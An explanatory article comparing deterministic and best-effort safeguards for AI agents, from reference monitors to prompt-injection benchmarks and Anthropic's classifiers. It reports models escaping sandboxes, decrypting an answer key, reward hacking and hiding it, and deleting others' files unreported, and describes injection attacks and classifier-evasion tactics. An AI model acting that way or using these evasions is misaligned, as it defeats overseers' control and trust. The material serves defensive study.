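# Deterministic and best-effort safeguards around AI systems

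## What a deterministic safeguard would be

Safeguards around AI systems come in two kinds, best-effort and deterministic. A best-effort safeguard lowers the chance of a bad outcome, but its designers expect it to miss some cases. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and using a classifier, a trained model that labels text or actions as allowed or forbidden. A deterministic safeguard enforces an exactly stated rule on every input, provided that its stated assumptions hold. File permissions are an everyday example. If a program doesn't have permission to open a file, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the program's purpose or how often it tries.

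The difference matters more now that AI models do more than write. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or email, over many steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which a user states a task in plain language and the model calls tools in a loop until it has finished. For example, an agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary will search the mailbox, open messages and write a file. A bad tool call takes effect as soon as it runs, whereas a bad answer in a chat window does little until a person acts on it.

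A common precaution is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program inside it can reach. *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists three sources of harm that a sandbox may need to protect against. A user may misuse the agent, out of malice or carelessness. An outside attacker may reach it through files, tools or the network, often by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content so that the agent reads and follows them. And the model itself may do something harmful that nobody requested. At Anthropic, Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and one identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

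Much of the appeal of a deterministic safeguard is that it works the same way against the user, an attacker and the model. For example, if a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can leak it.

### Three meanings of one word

Engineers use "deterministic" in at least three senses. It can mean that the same input always gives the same output (reproducibility), that a stated rule holds on all inputs (exact enforcement), or that the safeguard never fails in practice (infallibility). A lot of confusion about AI safeguards comes from people proving that a safeguard has one of these properties and then advertising it as having another.

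By default, language models can give different answers to the same question, even with the randomness turned off. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) asked an open-weight model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

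The answers vary because computers round when they add, so the order of additions slightly changes the sum, and that order depends partly on how many requests the server is processing at once. One user's answer therefore depends on how busy other users keep the server. When Thinking Machines switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

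*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formal specification. For a fixed model and deployment configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state must yield bit-for-bit identical scores for the next token at every output position that both requests reach. The "deterministic" modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, did not always meet this requirement. With one small Google model, all four configurations the team tried produced mismatches in every category of test. The team's own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a machine-checked proof, which assumes that some components are correct, including the compiler that produces the graphics processor code.

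Reproducibility is achievable, but it is not evidence of correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition and still produce the wrong tokens. A classifier on such a server will always give the same text the same label. If it labels a disguised customer list "harmless" once, it will do so every time, which if anything helps an attacker.

Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons for not building security on a model's judgement. A monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. And attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look benign but cause a violation. Bitwise reproducibility solves none of these problems. If an attacker makes 100 different attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 −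 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better.

A safeguard can enforce a rule exactly even if its behaviour varies from run to run. For example, a proxy (a program that relays network requests) might choose at random between two servers for each request but always refuse destinations that are not on its allowlist, the list of permitted destinations.

No safeguard is infallible. A permission check can fail if the operating system has a bug, an administrator mistypes a setting, or someone steals the disk. An engineer can truthfully promise only that a safeguard will enforce its rule exactly under stated conditions.

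### Guarantees with conditions attached

Written out, the offer has this form:

If assumptions A1, A2, …, An all hold, then property P holds for every input.

A best-effort safeguard only supports the claim that P held in some percentage of cases on inputs like those in the test set. That percentage is an average over a particular collection of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs outside it. A deterministic safeguard's claim covers every input, including attacks the designer never thought of.

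*Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the edge of an agent's sandbox, is a good example because it makes few assumptions. It assumes that the monitor controls every channel to the outside, that the company serving the model does not collude with the attacker, and that the host machine and the monitor work correctly. If these assumptions hold, then whatever the agent does, every effect that leaves the sandbox passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and no effect that the monitor refuses becomes visible outside.

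*Trident* (2026) proves a similar theorem about an agent's authority. The agent's executed calls stay within a ceiling fixed for the task, apart from exceptions and policy changes allowed by the approval process. The theorem rests on five groups of assumptions, including that the tools are described honestly and that the gateway for human approvals is trustworthy.

The *Kairos* guarantees hold whatever the monitor decides, even if it approves everything. This is the first thing to check in any such claim. The guaranteed property P may be true and still much weaker than what the system's owner wanted.

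The conditional form also helps investigators when something goes wrong. If the proof is sound and P fails, at least one of A1 to An must have been false, so they start with a finite list of possible causes. They have no such list when a classifier misses an attack, because it was always going to miss some.

### Anderson's reference monitor

Most of this thinking goes back to around 1970, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that defences against outsiders were largely adequate and that the unsolved threat was the malicious user, who already has access to the machine and can write programs on it. That description also fits an agent with a shell. The operating systems of the time had more than 100,000 instructions, most of which ran with unrestricted privilege,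 so a flaw almost anywhere could give an attacker control of the whole machine, and nobody could check all the code.

Anderson proposed concentrating the checking in one place, a reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so, distinguishing reading from writing. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. The system must invoke it on every access, including the operating system's own. It must also be small enough for analysis and testing to establish that it is correct.

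People tend to skip the condition about size, but it makes the other two believable. It leads to the idea of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that a part's failure would void the guarantee, so every item in the trusted computing base adds an assumption. *Kairos* puts the isolation layer, the monitor and the host inside it, and leaves the agent and its model outside. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that many agent systems instead rely on the model to refuse bad actions, which makes the model part of the trusted computing base. They compare this to building memory protection on a hardware bit that only probably works.

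In an agent, a reference monitor sits between the model and its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends each tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and tests that state against the policy. If the state passes, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

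*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains why the same check cannot be placed in the agent's instructions. A prompt rule reaches the model in the same stream of text as the untrusted data it should control, and that data can override the rule however carefully it is worded. Moving the check outside the model is necessary but not sufficient. The check must also cover every path from the agent to the world, and a monitor that is itself a language model still receives text that the agent controls.

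### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that is tamper-proof, always invoked and correct cannot enforce some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules cannot be enforced by monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor can use only what has already happened in the current execution.

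Schneider derived three requirements from this. The rule must judge each execution without comparing it to others. Once a partial execution has broken the rule, no later step can make it acceptable again. And every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three are safety properties (a computer science term that predates AI safety and is unrelated to it). They have the form "this bad event never happens".

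Access control fits, since the bad event is a forbidden operation. Schneider's example of a rule that bars a program from sending any message after it has read a file also fits. The monitor needs one bit of memory to enforce this rule. It starts in the state "no file read", where it permits everything. The first read moves it to "file read", where it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

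A monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce "every user eventually gets a turn", because however long a user has waited, the turn might still come. It cannot enforce a deadline in seconds either. Missing the deadline is a definite bad event, but stopping the program does not prevent the deadline from passing.

For agents, the most important policies that a monitor cannot enforce exactly are those on information flow, which concern whether a secret influences what an observer learns. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file and then emails someone "Let's meet on Tuesday." Whether the email leaks anything depends on whether the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the file been different, and the monitor cannot observe that alternative execution. It can only enforce something stricter, such as forbidding all email after the agent reads the file. A designer can always choose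 a stricter rule, because forbidding more never violates a safety property. At the extreme, the monitor would let nothing run, and Schneider warns about the drawbacks of moving in that direction.

Six years later, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* corrected the result in one respect. The class of rules that Schneider had described is an upper bound, and it includes some that no monitor can enforce in practice. The paper also showed that a mechanism that may alter the program, instead of only stopping it, can enforce rules that a halting monitor cannot. Its example is a file whose existence must stay secret. A halting monitor cannot enforce this because it would have to determine whether the program behaves as it would have if the file were absent. A mechanism that deletes the file's name from every directory listing enforces it easily without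 judging the program's behaviour, and keeping passwords out of the sandbox works the same way.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, sets a different limit. It concerns properties of what programs do, rather than how their text looks. Unless such a property is true of every program or of none, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it. Whether a script will ever send the customer file is a question of this type. Because agents write scripts all the time, the theorem can seem to rule out any guarantee about them.

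The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is correct about all programs. It is still possible to prove a particular program correct, or to build a checker that sometimes rejects programs unnecessarily. Hamlen and colleagues give a simple example. No checker can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but a checker can accept only programs that stop within 100 steps. It will reject good programs that need 101 steps, but it will never accept one that runs forever.

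Enforcing a rule at run time is even easier, because the monitor does not need to predict what a program will do. Suppose no program may write to the first 512 cells of a disk. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever break this rule, but a monitor can check each attempted write with a single comparison and block it if the address is below 512. The drawback, as Hamlen and colleagues note, is that the violation may surface late, when the program is partway through its work and may need to undo what it has done. If an agent has already sent four of five emails, undoing that may be impossible.

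### Lampson's confinement problem

The classic treatment of information flow, Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), came well before Schneider's result. It considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Ordinary access control keeps the program away from the customer's other files, but it doesn't stop the program from leaking the data the customer gave it. Lampson also noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves bad output as evidence.

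Lampson sorted the escape routes into three groups. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read from, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it can encode a few bits. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the pattern by measuring how fast the machine runs. The signal is noisy, but with suitable coding it gets through reliably, though slowly.

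Forbidding the confined program from calling any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson called this rule impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal, so they would have to be forbidden too. The alternative is to find and block every channel, but Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. A less demanding option, for customers who can tolerate some leakage, is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

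The protection that a limit on leakage gives depends on the secret. At one bit per second, a channel can leak 10,800 bytes a day, enough for a few hundred names with telephone numbers. For agents, covert channels may be less of a worry than legitimate output. A standardised bill can be restricted to a few bits or tens of bits of information, but an agent's output is usually prose, which would be useless if restricted that much.

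### "The customer file must not leave the company"

A company might have an agent that answers questions from its sales staff. The agent can read the customer file, run scripts and send email. Management's one requirement is that the customer file must not leave the company. There are three obvious places to put this requirement.

The company can write the rule into the agent's instructions, nearly word for word. The instruction then covers what the company cares about. A capable model will probably understand that sending out a summary or screenshot of the file breaks the rule, and that giving a copy to the finance department next door does not. But the instruction is not enforced. Nothing stops the email if the model misreads the situation or follows an injected instruction, and there is no property P that holds for every input.

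The company can instead have a classifier label each outgoing message as containing customer data or not, and have the mail system block the messages labeled as containing it. If all mail passes through this check and the mail system works, it is guaranteed that no message the classifier labels as customer data goes out. Management wanted a stronger guarantee, that no customer data goes out at all. The classifier can miss customer data, and an attacker will look for ways to disguise it as something else. The check also doesn't cover routes other than email, such as the scripts.

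The third possibility is a firewall, a filter on network traffic, that drops every packet from the agent's machine unless its destination is one of the company's internal addresses. A packet's destination is a number, so the comparison is exact and the agent's wording can't change the result. But the rule no longer mentions the customer file. The firewall blocks a harmless request for the weather forecast and passes the entire file to any internal address. The rule also counts a legitimate backup as leaving the company if the documents are kept with an outside cloud provider, and it counts a copy on a contractor's laptop as staying inside if the laptop has an internal address.

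Schneider had already seen this difficulty in the rule about reading and sending, which captures the informal requirement only if the designer has identified every way to send a message, including those deep in the system. For a firewall, the difficulty lies in the permitted destinations. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about its Cowork product, whose allowlist included Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot run without them. Although the allowlist worked exactly as written, an attacker could get the agent to send a user's files to that approved address, where they ended up in the attacker's account.

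The company could still extend the firewall's guarantee to cover what management asked for by adding assumptions. It would have to assume that all traffic from the agent's machine passes through the firewall, that the firewall works, and that its list of addresses is right. It would also have to assume that no machine at a permitted address forwards the file outside, that no employee carries it out, and that nobody outside can read a covert channel. Most of these assumptions concern things the firewall does not control. For example, the company's mail server has an internal address and is meant to send messages outside the company, so it now belongs to the trusted computing base.

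## Instructions, training and human approval

Most agents have a system prompt, text that the developer places ahead of the conversation. It typically describes the agent's job and tools and gives rules such as "never send customer data outside the company". The software that runs the model joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tool calls into one long sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part came from. The model uses that sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A rule in the system prompt works by shifting these probabilities, so that a call to the email tool with a customer list attached becomes much less likely.

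Safety training shifts the same probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers give the model examples of good responses, or let it produce responses and reward the better ones, until it is more likely to refuse a dangerous request than comply. Some also train it on conflicting instructions, a technique called the instruction hierarchy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training a model to give more weight to text whose position or marker identifies it as trusted.

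Instructions and training don't remove an agent's abilities, so an agent with an email tool can still send an email after being told or trained not to. Instructions also don't change the machine the agent runs on. In four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, Claude's instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

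### Why a model cannot enforce the boundary

A language model receives the developer's rule and the attacker's web page in a single stream of text. It has no separate record to check against, like the file permissions that an operating system consults and a program cannot alter.

Markers that label text by its source give limited protection. Software can make the label "this came from the web" perfectly reliable by stripping forged markers out of a page before the model reads it, but the model's response to the label is learned. The label is one of thousands of influences on the next token, and whoever wrote the page controls many of the others. An enforced boundary would prevent every possible page from producing a forbidden action, while training can only make pages that produce one harder to find.

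Having an agent ignore every instruction it finds in data would not be enough either. Someone who asks an agent to "deal with the requests in my inbox" wants it to do what the emails ask, within reason. The agent has to judge which requests the user would want it to carry out, and it can't determine that from a marker.

Syed and colleagues describe current models' failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text as a basic weakness. They cite an early benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which prompt injections worked on a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time.

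### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers have published many ways to strengthen the boundary with better prompts and more training, often reporting that almost no attacks got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve such defences. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to each defence and kept revising them based on the results. The attacks bypassed all twelve defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

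Three of the defences rely on prompts. Two of these are Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

Three other defences, which train the model on examples of attacks, did no better. The reported success rate of prompt injections against MetaSecAlign was 2%, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, and Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse), failed 100% of the time on the benchmark used. In most of the successful attacks on these trained models, the model treated the attacker's text as text from the system's operator, the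 error the training was meant to prevent.

The remaining six were four detectors that screen text for attacks and two schemes that depend on a check hidden from the attacker. Attacks succeeded 71% of the time against one detector, somewhat less often than against the others. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios where the two could be compared, one automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

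These are worst-case results, because the team had ample computing power and, in some tests, feedback such as a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Since the defences came with different benchmarks, the percentages can't be used to rank them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but their results undermine the near-zero figure from a fixed test set.

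### What a low success rate is worth

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The success rate rose to around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

Simple probability gives a rough idea of how the first number should lead to the second. As in the earlier example of 100 attempts at 1% each, if n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

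1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a p = 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An attacker would need 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The measured 5–6% is lower than the formula predicts, even though the attacker could adapt, which should raise the rate. Part of the gap may be due to rounding. If the true single-attempt rate were 0.05%, the formula would give 4.9%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is a poor assumption because some targets are much easier to break than others. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking one scenario in ten, and the other nine can't be broken at all. The average single-attempt rate is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker would have broken 63% of the vulnerable scenarios, or 6.3% of all scenarios.

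An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, shows the same effect, and it is too large to be explained by rounding. The Decoder gives Gray Swan's results for that model after one, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Formula, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | about 0.1% | 0.1% |
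| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, almost no cases would have withstood 100 attempts, but 37% did. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers can learn from their failures, and one who finds a reliable attack can reuse it against everyone running the same model. The formula is therefore a baseline, and there is no substitute for measuring success at the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

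In a public challenge in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but that still amounted to 157,308 breaks.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with additional safeguards, and that the model did far worse in a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on its successor, Opus 5, failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

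Zero out of 129 is an impressive result but not a guarantee. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. Real attacks are not a random sample either. The same article notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Buyers of other models can't assume similar numbers. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the tracker's results for the chance that at least one of 15 different injection attacks succeeds. They range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that attackers have improved along with the defences. "Ignore previous instructions" used to be enough, but attacks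 are now long, elaborate passages.

### When the user delivers the attack

All of these injection tests put the hostile text in something the agent reads. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, the hostile text was in the user's own request. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email asking for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one part had the agent send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. The team then repeated it, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 tries.

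The 96% and 0.1% failure rates come from tests that pose different problems. A model resists prompt injection largely by comparing what a piece of text asks for with what the user wants. If a web page tells an agent to upload a password when the user only asked for a summary, the mismatch is a warning sign. There was no mismatch in the exercise, because the user had typed the instruction and, as far as the model could tell, wanted the credentials sent. Developers sometimes move credentials between machines for good reasons. Anthropic's engineers think a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

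More training could make the model treat any request involving credentials as suspect, but it would then refuse some legitimate work. Training could not supply the missing fact that the employee had been tricked. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network connections would have worked.

The team later posted the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it as evidence. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read those messages. Any agent that came across the prompt could have treated it as an instruction, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

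### Harm without an attacker

Training also has to prevent harm that neither an attacker nor a user asked for. One measurable form is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's check by cheating instead of doing the task properly. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

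The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so the choice of model matters a great deal, but small gaps between models mean much less. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. That is still clearly better than its predecessor, Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan, which funds its own public tests, sells private evaluations to AI developers.

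A good result on one hazard doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Google's newest models are among the hardest to hijack, yet they cheat more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

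Cheating rates also depend on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating. Most did not admit it when asked, which makes questioning an agent afterwards an unreliable way to supervise it.

AI agents are also more likely to cheat after seeing another agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

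This is a problem for the retry formula. A company that measures a 2% cheating rate on isolated agents might expect about five cheats from a team of 256. But the first cheat raises the probability of the next, so the team could end up with many times that number. The 2% rate doesn't carry over to the team because each agent's context now includes its teammates' work.

Training can create the problem. Developers reward models for reaching a goal, and a model that fools the scoring earns the reward too. InternetUA's article mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

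### Human approval

The obvious backup is human approval. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed the user's permission to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. Part of this safeguard is deterministic, because if the software works, none of these actions happens until someone clicks "allow". But that person may approve an action they should have refused, so human approval is a best-effort safeguard.

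Users accepted roughly 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent tries to do is harmless and an attentive user might approve just as much. But the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks at Anthropic. A user in the habit of approving can easily miss a dangerous request, because it looks much like the dozens of harmless ones before it.

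Asking for approval less often helps. Anthropic cut approval prompts by 84% by putting the agent in a sandbox and letting it work there largely without interruption, and has since handed some of the remaining approvals to a classifier. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching for an agent that has gone off course may be a better use of attention than judging every command, though it becomes harder when the commands are more complicated or the user runs several agents at once.

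Approval also works only if users understand what they are being asked to approve. A programmer can usually tell what a shell command will delete. Anthropic decided that it couldn't expect this of office workers using its Cowork product, so it gave them a fixed boundary instead. Approval also offers little protection when the user has been deceived, even if that user is an expert. An employee who has just pasted in a colleague's instructions will probably approve the steps in them.

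A request for approval has to come before the action it covers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, an attacker's code could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying that processing until after the user answered.

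A more basic limit on human approval is the work it requires. Syed and colleagues define agentic systems partly by humans intervening much less often than the agent acts. A person who carefully checked every step would avoid many errors but would also do much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

### Harms nobody wrote a rule for

The case for relying on best-effort safeguards is that exact rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. In one of the Gray Swan runs that Faisal describes, an agent was assigned to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent needed permission to delete files to do its job, so an ordinary permission check would have allowed this. Avoiding it required the agent to understand that other people's work matters,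 and to check or ask first.

An engineer could write a rule against deleting files in use, and probably should, but the next accident will be different. Syed and colleagues point out that agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate, so safe behaviour has to extend beyond the cases seen in training. Only a safeguard with something like judgement can cover those situations. Preventing harm inside the permitted area also requires such a safeguard, because a sandbox that keeps an agent in one folder does not protect the files in that folder. So does preventing harmful advice, which reaches the user through the assistant's replies, the one channel that every assistant must keep open.

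Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody spelled out. A designer who relies only on written rules has to foresee those routes. A well-trained model may decline to take them, and an attentive user may notice if it takes one.

It is hard to establish how often either will happen, because test sets contain only situations that somebody thought of. A cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios is weak evidence about scenarios that weren't tested.

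## Classifiers that screen inputs, outputs and actions

A developer who doesn't want to rely on a model's own refusals can have a second model, called a classifier, check the first model's inputs and outputs. Because the classifier doesn't have to help users, its makers can train it only to tell allowed text from forbidden text. When it flags something, ordinary software always stops the response, but the classifier can mislabel text, like the mail filter in the sales example.

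Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules, which allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. It then generates synthetic examples from the constitution and trains classifiers on them. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it used 23.7% more compute and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most forbidden requests.

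Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attacks scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question. However, a model reasons less well when it has to encode its answers. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The gap between those two scores is worrying because it suggests that a better disguise could weaken the model's reasoning less.

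### Constitutional Classifiers++ step by step

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which works in three steps.

The first step is a linear probe. For every token, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. The more an exchange resembles the harmful ones the probe was trained on, the higher the score. The probe keeps a running average of the score over recent tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. Because the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation and can run on all traffic.

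If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic. The second classifier receives the question and the answer together, which makes disguised answers much easier to recognise. Because the probe never refuses requests itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

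The last step combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the system blocks any answer with a final score above zero, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer goes through. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the answer, even though the larger model's score alone would have allowed it. The probe gets more than half the weight despite taking little compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that its errors overlap less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' errors do with each other.

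In December 2025, the team tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores traffic without acting on the scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic contrasts this with the original 0.38%, but the paper also reports 0.073% for its own version of the older design, so much of the improvement came before the new architecture. The saving in computing is clearer, since the new system's overhead is 3.5% of the older one's.

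### What 1,700 hours of attacks found

A system can have a low refusal rate because it catches nothing, so Anthropic also paid people to attack the system (red teaming). The red teamers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and a universal jailbreak had to succeed on all eight.

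The red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The older design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This suggests a real improvement, but the count is too small to be sure.

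The lack of a known universal jailbreak is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. Participants in the bounty programme for an intermediate version of the system also found none, but expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Screening what an agent does

A classifier can also check actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature that hands most of the coding agent's permission prompts to a classifier. Some actions, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder, skip the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions must pass it before they run.

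The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. Removing this text only partly answers the objection that a monitor built from a language model receives text the agent controls, because the agent still writes the tool calls. Without the tool results, the classifier also can't always tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

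When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

Like the weapons system, auto mode has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

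| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With any classifier that produces a score, lowering the threshold for blocking catches more dangerous actions but also stops more harmless ones. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

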